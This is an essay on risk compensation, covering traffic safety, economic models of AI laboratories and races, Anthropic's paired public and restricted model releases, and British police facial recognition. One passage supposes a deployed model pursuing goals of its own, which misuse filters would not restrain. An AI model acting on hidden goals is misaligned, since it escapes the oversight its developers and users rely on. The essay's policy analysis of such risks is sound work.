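Many later studies of ordinary traffic found little or no compensation. Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger* concludes that tests of the idea usually give ambiguous results or strongly contradict it. The article also says the idea was useful to people who disliked safety rules for other reasons. When Peltzman published his paper, every American state except California required motorcyclists to wear helmets, and motorcycle associations were campaigning against these laws as an infringement of personal liberty.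 They could now also cite an economist's argument that safety rules don't save lives.

People must respond to safety measures by taking at least some extra risk. If governments banned seat belts and carmakers fitted every steering wheel with a spike pointing at the driver's chest, people would drive more carefully. The dispute is about how large the effect is with real safety measures. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain why this is hard to settle. Crash tests suggested that seat belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45%, but the tests couldn't measure whether drivers would go faster because they were wearing belts. Police accident reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed, so they can't show whether belts made some people reckless or how many careful people wore belts and never crashed.

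These criticisms apply equally to studies that found no compensation and studies that found a lot. Maheshri and Winston have a stake in the argument, since in 2006 they and a colleague found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. But they also report that the rate of road deaths in the United States fell by about 3% a year on average between 1920 and 2010. Better roads and stricter policing contributed to the fall, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers always cancel out engineers' safety improvements.

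### A laboratory that chooses its own risk

Trammell's essay, which he published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do good efficiently, replaces the driver with an AI laboratory. People outside the laboratory first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The laboratory then chooses a level of capabilities, *C*, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe that ends everything or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

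P = e^(−C/S).

If the laboratory builds nothing, its capabilities, *C*, are 0 and survival is certain. Survival becomes less likely as *C* rises, but more slowly when the amount of safety work, *S*, is large. If the laboratory doubles its safety work, it can double its capabilities at the same risk.

The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

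P × (C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The derivative with respect to *C* is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]. The 1 in the brackets is what the laboratory gains from a little more capability, and (C + k)/S is what it loses through the extra risk to everything it already has. The two are equal when C + k = S, so the best choice is

C = S − k,

or 0 if *S* is no greater than *k*, because then even the first step costs more than it gains. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives P = e^(−(1 − k/S)). As *S* grows, *k*/*S* shrinks and the probability of survival falls towards 37%.

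The table shows the results for *k* = 1. In the last two columns, a cap stops the laboratory from raising *C* above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capabilities, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capabilities, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

Without a cap, every increase in safety work beyond the first row makes a catastrophe more likely. At *S* = 1 the technology is so dangerous that the laboratory doesn't use it and everyone survives, but at *S* = 2 it is just safe enough to be worth trying.

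The laboratory isn't making a mistake by its own standards. The expected value of its choice rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4, because it gets more in return for the risk. Someone who wanted the same things would welcome the safety work even though it lowered the chance of survival, but people who would get few of the benefits and would die in the catastrophe have good reason to object.

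The effect of safety work depends on *k*. If people at the laboratory thought life without AI was as bad as extinction, *k* would be 0 and survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. If they thought it was worse than extinction, *k* would be negative and safety work would make survival more likely. Trammell considers a positive *k* more typical, which is surely right, since most people would rather go on living as they do now than die.

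He explains the result by comparing safety work to an improvement in carrot farming. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may spend some of the saving on potatoes, or she may buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, the laboratory wants both capabilities and survival, and safety work of this kind lets it gain capabilities while giving up less of its chance of survival. If *k* is positive, the laboratory is willing enough to substitute one for the other that it ends up with a lower chance of survival than before.

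#### Why a limit on capabilities matters

With the cap, survival falls to 47% and then recovers. Once *S* reaches 4, the laboratory is doing as much as it can, so further safety work can't lead it to do more. Guest and colleagues, whom Trammell cites, called this the "dangerous valley problem" in 2023. A little safety work can be worse than none, but adding much more can raise survival again. In this example survival never quite returns to 100%, because a laboratory that builds something always runs some risk.

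Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them and fewer people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying attractive, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to respond by flying more recklessly, because passengers would gain little from it beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. The comparison is loose because airlines can learn from a crash, whereas the catastrophe in the model happens only once.

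Trammell gives heroin as his example of a product on the near side of the valley. It kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away from it. Trammell expects that if chemists made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

Unlike the laboratory in the model, real laboratories do safety work of their own and don't know the true risk. If a laboratory believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, then at *S* = 2 it will choose capabilities of 3 instead of 1, and the true probability of survival will be 22% instead of 61%. Exaggerated claims about a safety method can therefore do harm even if the method works.

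If a laboratory has already settled on its plans, safety work makes those plans safer, and the danger grows only when the laboratory revises them. This delay is a benefit, but it also makes the effect easy to miss early on. A researcher who publishes a safety method and sees no change in the laboratories' plans a month later has learned very little about what they will do in two years.

### Whether laboratories are holding back

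The main objection to applying this model to AI is that fear of disaster may not be slowing laboratories down. Drivers compensate for better brakes because fear of a crash had been keeping their speed down. One reader replied to Trammell that AI developers were showing no such "meaningful restraint" and might go on at full speed until they either succeeded or caused a disaster. Such a laboratory is always at its cap, so safety work can't speed it up and only makes people safer.

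Trammell mostly agreed about the present. He wrote in 2024 that the systems of the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of them was not holding laboratories back much. He expected this to change if a system offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of disaster, because laboratories would then have a strong reason to hold back and a lot to gain by going ahead. He did not claim to know how large the effect would be for AI.

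The same reader pointed out that much safety research informs people about a system's danger without directly reducing it. If several developers are holding back, the one who worries least may decide for everyone by going ahead. Research that gives them a shared understanding of the danger makes this less likely. Such research can increase restraint, so the model's result doesn't apply to it.

Another reader doubted that laboratories and safety researchers want different things. Many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from AI and would accept some risk to get them, so the disagreement may be over how large the risk is. Trammell thought values differed as well, because a person who mainly wants wonderful results within a few decades will take risks more readily than one who cares a great deal about distant generations. The distinction matters because better evidence of the danger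 might change the behaviour of a laboratory that had underestimated it, but not of one that understood the danger and preferred to take the chance.

### Rivals

A laboratory also has to consider what happens if a competitor develops the technology first. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to use a technology that could cause a disaster for both. They find that if the states are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer will do less good than expected or even do harm.

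An invented example shows why a rival's hostility matters. Suppose a state can deploy a bold version of a new weapon or a cautious one. It has a 20% chance of losing the race with the bold version and a 50% chance with the cautious one, which also has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster would do the state 100 units of harm, compared with 30 for losing to a moderately hostile rival and 80 for losing to a very hostile one.

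At first, the bold version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Against the moderate rival, its expected harm is 26, with 20 from the disaster and 6 from losing. The cautious version's is 2 plus 15, or 17, so the state chooses caution. Then researchers halve the bold version's risk to 10%. Its expected harm falls to 16, and the state switches to it. Against the very hostile rival, the bold version was already the better choice, with an expected harm of 36 compared with 42 for the cautious version, so the state keeps using it and the research halves its risk of disaster.

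| Rival | Choice and disaster risk before the research | Choice and disaster risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hostile | Cautious, 2% | Bold, 10% |
| Very hostile | Bold, 20% | Bold, 10% |

So the same discovery multiplies the danger by five for the moderate pair and halves it for the very hostile pair. States that dread losing already take the biggest gamble available, so they have nothing riskier to switch to. This is the same as the objection about restraint, except that the cause is fear of an enemy instead of enthusiasm for the technology. Hostility still doesn't make anyone safer, because the very hostile pair is always in at least as much danger as the moderate pair.

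The size of the improvement also matters. Against the moderate rival, cutting the bold version's risk from 20% to 12% would change nothing, because the state would still choose caution. Cutting it to 10% would do harm, because the state would switch to the bold version. Only cutting the risk below 2% would leave the state safer than at the start.

Stafford and colleagues also find that the state in second place can be the more dangerous one. When hostility is high and that state is close behind, it will cut corners for a chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if it catches up. A less hostile or less capable state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a related model to suggest that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference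 to who wins.

#### People playing at a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment on how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants played in pairs, each running a company that was developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units.

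Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose their earnings from the race to a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds would face a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, also did not predict their choices.

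The experiment also works as a test of risk compensation, though it isn't presented as one. Going from 90% to 60% is a safety improvement, and players didn't respond by taking more risks, so they kept the whole benefit. But they often chose unsafe development in every group, even at 90%, so they may not have been holding back much in the first place. They seemed somewhat bolder in the 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round.

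The rival's behavior mattered more. When two players were level and one had just chosen safely, an unsafe move by the other raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80% to 90%. If this holds outside the experiment, and making one developer's system safer encouraged that developer to hurry, its rivals would be encouraged to hurry too, even if their own systems were no safer than before. A model of a single laboratory would miss this effect.

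The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players whose own last choice had been unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. These findings were also exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, while the usual worry about AI is that a developer will endanger everyone else.

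#### Safety work that doesn't slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gets the full commercial benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its share of the danger its speed adds. In the main example, the takeoff takes 18 months, whereas it would take 69 if all three laboratories followed the rule that was best for them jointly.

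The chance of a catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common rule. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5% would lower the chance in the race to 53.6%. So in this model more safety work helps, but much less than an agreement to slow down.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and adjusted the model so that racing laboratories would match them. Those two figures are therefore assumptions, not results, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The comparison is more useful than the numbers. Safety rules that let a laboratory choose its speed leave it with the same reason to hurry. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them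 to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so the model predicts that it won't slow them down.

One laboratory can't do much about this alone because, in the model, its rivals slow down only partway when it adopts the slower pace.

### Safety work that replaces other safety work

Better safety work by one group can also lead another group to do less, which economists call crowding out. For example, a company that receives a safer model may spend less on checking it. This differs from risk compensation because it can happen without anyone using the system more dangerously.

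*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this question in a market where one provider sells access to a language model and several competing businesses build products on it. The businesses might be travel agencies whose customer chatbots save them money but sometimes cause accidents, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for additional safety training.

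Each agency wants a certain total amount of training, which depends on how much accidents would harm it and how much training costs. It adds whatever the provider hasn't already done. If it wants 100 units and the provider's training is worth 40 to it, the agency adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the agency cuts its own to 30 and the total is still 100. The chatbot becomes safer only when the provider's contribution goes above 100.

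Within that range, the provider's extra effort doesn't improve safety, but it doesn't backfire either. Tsoy finds that the agencies' cuts never reduce the total. This result is more reassuring than Trammell's, but narrower. The total measures the training behind the chatbot, while the number of accidents also depends on how much people use it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

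A different problem in this model is that the provider may do too little safety training. The training helps every agency at once, but the fees the provider negotiates don't pay it for the whole benefit. A legal minimum for safety can raise the total, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Competition tends to make the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because accidents are expensive and each agency wants its product to be cheaper to run than its rivals'.

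### One model released in two forms

In 2024 Trammell and his critic agreed that AI laboratories were not holding back much. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, which was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the company shared it only with selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so that they could strengthen their software against AI attacks. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous to release more widely.

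The wider release came on 9 June, less than three months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Anthropic gave selected partners a second version, Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both versions use the same base model, but that Mythos 5 drops Fable's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity.

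Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. It did so again on 9 November, when it announced Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

The pairs are useful evidence because both versions use the same underlying model. Usually, a new model with better safeguards is also more capable, so it is hard to tell which change led to the wider release. Here the public gets the version with safeguards, and only approved organisations get the version without them. Anthropic evidently treats the safeguards as a condition of general release. Since *C* in Trammell's model includes how widely a laboratory deploys its system, this looks like the first step of risk compensation, in which a safety improvement leads to more use.

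Other companies have made similar decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Trammell had suggested that RLHF worked similarly, by making models reliable enough that laboratories felt comfortable releasing more powerful ones. This effect is separate from how much RLHF increased investment in AI.

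It is less clear that Anthropic would have kept the model private without safeguards. Engadget reports that a week before the June release, the company said it was working as quickly as possible to make a model of this class available. It may have been determined to release one anyway, in which case the safeguards affected when and how it did so more than whether it did. By June the partners had also had about two months to repair their software, which would have made the release less dangerous even without safeguards. Lower prices, as well as safeguards, might lead people to use the model more. In September Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for reusing information the model had already processed, which should make long-running AI agents cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

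Wider use does not by itself mean more danger. Suppose that general release gives the model 1,000 times as many users, and that they are no more likely than the partners to attempt something harmful. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, ten times as many will succeed as when only the partners had access. The safeguards would have to stop 99.9% to keep the number the same, and more if the public includes a larger share of criminals than the partners do. But if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model to everyone without safeguards, stopping 99% of attempts prevents 99% of the harm. The same safeguards can therefore seem to increase harm or prevent most of it, depending on what Anthropic would have done without them. Release dates and product descriptions are not enough to determine that, or how many attempts succeed.

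The safeguards that Axios describes are also meant only to stop people from misusing the model, not to stop the model from pursuing goals of its own. If Fable had such goals, a filter that blocked questions about viruses would do little to restrain it, and general release would give it far more opportunities to act on them. Anthropic could therefore reduce misuse by more than enough to offset the risk from having more users and still increase the danger from misalignment.

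## What British police did with flawed and corrected facial recognition

Risk compensation can happen only where fear of a bad result was holding people back. Britain's experience offers a way to check whether such fear restrained the police. For more than two years, forces there have searched a national database with software that their chiefs knew to be biased. One force stopped using its street cameras after a study found a different bias, then prepared to start again. Meanwhile the government bought better software and planned much wider use. The case against repair holds here only if errors restrained the police and correcting those errors let them expand their use of facial recognition.

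The order of events matters for both.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, orders tests of the database software while working to increase searches |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and then order a stricter threshold, which lasts about a month |
| August 2025 | Essex Police uses its live cameras for the last time before a pause |
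| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the tests and opens a consultation on a new law |
| January 2026 | The Home Office announces an increase in camera vans from 10 to 50 |
| March 2026 | Essex Police prepares to resume |
| November 2026 | The government promises a law, and corrected database software from 2027 |

### The national database

The Police National Database pools records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from several other agencies. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on its face-search software, police run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month against about 19 million photographs of people in custody. A trained operator looks through the results, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

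Officials worried about the system almost from the start. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the commissioner who oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints learned of the face search five days after it went live. He wrote to a chief constable, saying that difficult legal and political problems might well follow. His successor, Paul Wiles, warned in 2017 that the uneven quality of custody photographs could lead to false intelligence or wrongful allegations.

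The Home Office upgraded the search algorithm in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, tests the following year showed seven times as many correct matches, but the algorithm was still biased, with more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

In *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, Wilding and Milmo found that facial recognition searches rose 330% in a single year, in a collection that included many people who had never been charged. POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. Wilding and Boffey put the total for 2018 to 2024 at more than half a million, so if the two counts cover the same searches, about half were in 2024.

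#### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of software from the company Cognitec. Testers used photographs of the volunteers who had walked past police cameras in 2022, and searched for these people among about 180,000 custody photographs, a third each of Asian, Black and White people.

The volunteer's own photograph was in the collection for 3,513 searches, and the software ranked it first in all but three. The photograph was absent for another 3,914 searches, so any match would be wrong. The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches in which at least one photograph scored above the threshold.

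At a threshold of 0.8, false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The laboratory compared groups at 0.8 because false matches were common enough there to make a comparison possible. The rates are very different at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, White men |
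|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The average for Black people at 0.8 comes almost entirely from Black women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, 5.3% against 3.0%, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

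A false match harms a stranger in the database, who becomes a possible suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for. Which group is harmed most therefore depends partly on whose pictures police submit. The laboratory estimated each group's share of top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7 if the submitted pictures matched the make-up of recent arrests. White men made up 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the false matches. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but would be 27% of false matches, and Black women made up 1% but would be 9%. These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have. The laboratory also found that the choice of pictures can affect fairness more than the software's bias does.

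The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. That rate is consistent with the laboratory's results for a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

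#### The month of the stricter threshold

Police chiefs first heard about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Their council ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but gave forces fewer leads. Council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Forces got the decision reversed the month after it was made.

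At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The drop is much larger than the laboratory results would suggest, since raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in those tests lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. One explanation is that most of the lost leads were false, because the real database is about a hundred times the size of the test collection and holds far more strangers who might resemble a suspect. Another is that police pictures are worse than the laboratory's sharp photographs, so a correct match from a blurred still may score too low to pass a strict threshold.

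The reported figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Police gave up little if most of the lost leads were false, but the stricter threshold let offenders go if many were genuine. The leads can be valuable. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him, and an assault in a woman's home for which police had a suspect's name within ten minutes.

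Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. Police forces apparently found this to be true of the Cognitec software. This is also a good argument for improving the algorithm. Forces resisted the stricter threshold because it made them choose between leads and fairness, and a better algorithm should give them more of both.

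The Home Office relies on the people who check the results, and it says police have reissued training and guidance. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. That figure depends on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

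The data protection regulator could not put pressure on the police over the bias either, because it did not know about it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office said it had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier.

During that silence, other officials pressed for more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in April 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition. The inspectorate wanted forces to adopt a rule by June that officers should check an investigation's images against the database before closing it.

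#### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, whose software was also used in the search that led Florida police to Robert Dillon. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that, at some settings, the algorithm is highly accurate with no significant variation between groups, so the result depends on the settings as well as the software. The Home Office adds that police can consider changing the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. Police chiefs previously chose a setting that reduced bias, but dropped it after about a month.

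The same tests also covered checks by phone, in which officers photograph someone on the street whose identity they doubt, without arresting them and taking them into custody. England and Wales have no national service for this, and the Home Office says the results will help it consider creating one. So the work to replace a biased algorithm has also helped prepare for a new kind of search. Some people would benefit, because a phone check is better than a trip to the police station. But police who can check a face in seconds may check many people they would never have arrested.

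The correction has been slow. On 15 December 2025, Home Office minister Sarah Jones said she expected operational tests early in 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, said forces would be able to introduce the new algorithm from 2027, more than two years after the chiefs learned what was wrong with the old one.

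Jones also said the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to assess how well the human checks were working. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, draws on inspectors' findings on 291,341 police searches. It advises police to look for other evidence linking a person to the scene, get a second opinion from a trained person and write down each check before treating anyone as a suspect.

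### The test that police cite for live cameras

Live cameras have a better record on false matches, and police often cite an earlier laboratory test as evidence of this. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory reported on NeoFace, an NEC product that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a page on the police website Science & Technology in Policing, the main result for live use is that at some settings, differences between groups are not statistically significant.

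The dispute is over how far that result applies. It covers only forces that keep to those settings, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant. In the laboratory's later test of the Cognitec software, at a threshold of 0.85, false matches occurred in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none of the searches for White people, yet the laboratory judged the overall variation too small to be significant. A strict threshold produces so few false matches that a test can miss even a large relative gap. The laboratory calls a system equitable if its differences are not statistically significant, so a police force can accurately quote the word "equitable" and still mislead readers.

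Few false matches also means that few people are harmed by them, which is an achievement even if we don't know everything about those people's race. POST reports that with a threshold of 0.6, the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false. The true alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half of the people correctly recognised were not arrested as a result.

Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, told reporters that after a false alert, police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The force has since won a judicial review of its use of the cameras.

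Other forces have also cited tests of software that they don't use. Essex Police bought its system from Corsight, an Israeli company. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that in May 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality impact assessment, in which a public body considers whether its plans might discriminate. The assessment relied entirely on tests of other companies' algorithms, which were trained on different populations. Corsight had also claimed that its algorithm was more or less the least biased available, but NIST had no information to support that.

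### Essex

Essex Police had been using live facial recognition regularly since August 2024. It then commissioned tests of its own system from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory.

In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups.

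It also misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If mistakes fell at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers said the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Six errors are too few to measure a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

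#### When better recognition is a burden

The main finding is the reverse of that of *Gender Shades*, where software worked worst on darker-skinned women. Being easy to recognise is an advantage at a passport gate but a disadvantage for someone on a watchlist of people police want to arrest.

Suppose 100 Black people and 100 White people, all wanted for similar offences, walk past a camera, and the system recognises 60 of the Black people and 45 of the White people. Police can then arrest 15 more Black people than White people, even though the software misidentified nobody. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, similarly said that offenders who passed the cameras in Essex were more likely to be identified if they were Black.

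The extra 15 suspects were wanted too, and their victims are better off, but the suspects were treated unfairly compared with the White suspects the system missed. Watchlists can also include missing people, who benefit from higher recognition rates.

A company can close such a gap by improving recognition of everyone else, which leads to more arrests overall, or police can close it by accepting worse recognition of Black people, which leads to fewer. Both would satisfy a test for equal treatment, but an abolitionist would regard the first as an increase in police power. A company selling recognition software also has the most reason to choose the first. Wilding and Booth mention that the algorithm may have been overtrained on Black faces, so the gap could have resulted from an attempt to improve the software, although nobody has established that.

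#### The second test and the return to use

In the laboratory's test of the same software, Black men were again the most likely to be correctly matched and White men the least likely, but here the difference was not significant. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at two thresholds, 55 and 63.

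The two results are compatible. Both tests found the software best at recognising Black people or Black men, but only one found a gap large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The conditions also differed, because Cambridge tested cameras that Essex was deploying, while the laboratory ran its 2022 footage through the software. Essex Police says both studies found that surroundings affect how well the system works, so a result from one set of streets may not apply to another.

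Essex Police received the Cambridge results first and paused deployments while it waited for the laboratory's results, which arrived three months later. Its last deployment was on 26 August 2025. The public found out about the pause in March 2026, when the data regulator, the ICO, published its audit. The ICO says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had paused before the audit after finding potential accuracy and bias risks.

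During the pause, Essex Police took advice from an ethics committee and from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. Taylor advised against a threshold below 50 except in unusual circumstances, and against one above 55 because police might miss dangerous offenders. The force settled on 55. It also reviewed its earlier deployments and found no disparity between groups after an alert. But the gap that Cambridge measured was in which wanted people trigger an alert, and the force has no record of those the cameras miss.

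Corsight told the force that it had changed the software to reduce the disparity and was working on further improvements. By 20 March, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026), Essex was set to resume deployments with revised policies and a software update. The group's head of research, Jake Hurfurt, said that such mass surveillance had no place in a democracy, but that if police were going to use it, they should at least not discriminate. Essex was satisfied that it had dealt with the discrimination, but it could meet the objection to mass surveillance only by ending the deployments.

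### More cameras

The Essex pause had no visible effect on the national plan. In late January 2026, while Essex Police's cameras were still out of use, the Home Office announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50. In November, it described an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans available to forces.

Use was already large. POST counts 4.6 million faces scanned live in England and Wales during 2024. By March 2026 at least 13 forces had used the technology, and more followed that autumn:

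- Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough in its first operations, as Elworthy (2026), in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, reports.
- Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, borrowing equipment and experience from South Wales Police.
- Police in Norwich scanned over 7,000 people without a match, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest.

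Police are also starting to use fixed cameras. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used static cameras instead of vans. The Home Office credits the cameras with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and says overall crime in the area fell 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because it might have fallen anyway. Testing that would require a comparison with similar places that had no cameras. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, from December.

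Other deployments have found nobody, as in Norwich. Accuracy can't make a deployment worthwhile if the people on the watchlist don't come past.

Some of the new uses go beyond looking for fugitives. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were stopped without such an arrest, a burden that would not appear in any count of errors because the system had recognised them correctly. Many people will think that burden is reasonable for supervising sex offenders.

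The Home Office also plans to use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement. In The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), Kaelynn Narita of the campaign group the3million warns that mistakes in official records could lead to the wrong people being flagged. A better face algorithm wouldn't help them, because it would correctly match each person to a record that was itself wrong.

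### The law that is still to come

Britain has no law specifically about police facial recognition. The rules are spread across several laws and sets of guidance. On 4 December 2025, the day it published the database tests, the Home Office opened a consultation on replacing these rules. It announced the extra vans almost three weeks before the consultation closed.

The Home Office's response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promises specific powers and duties for the police and a single independent watchdog. According to the accompanying announcement, forces would have to use independently tested technology, and could use facial recognition only when officers believed wanted people might be in the area. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it.

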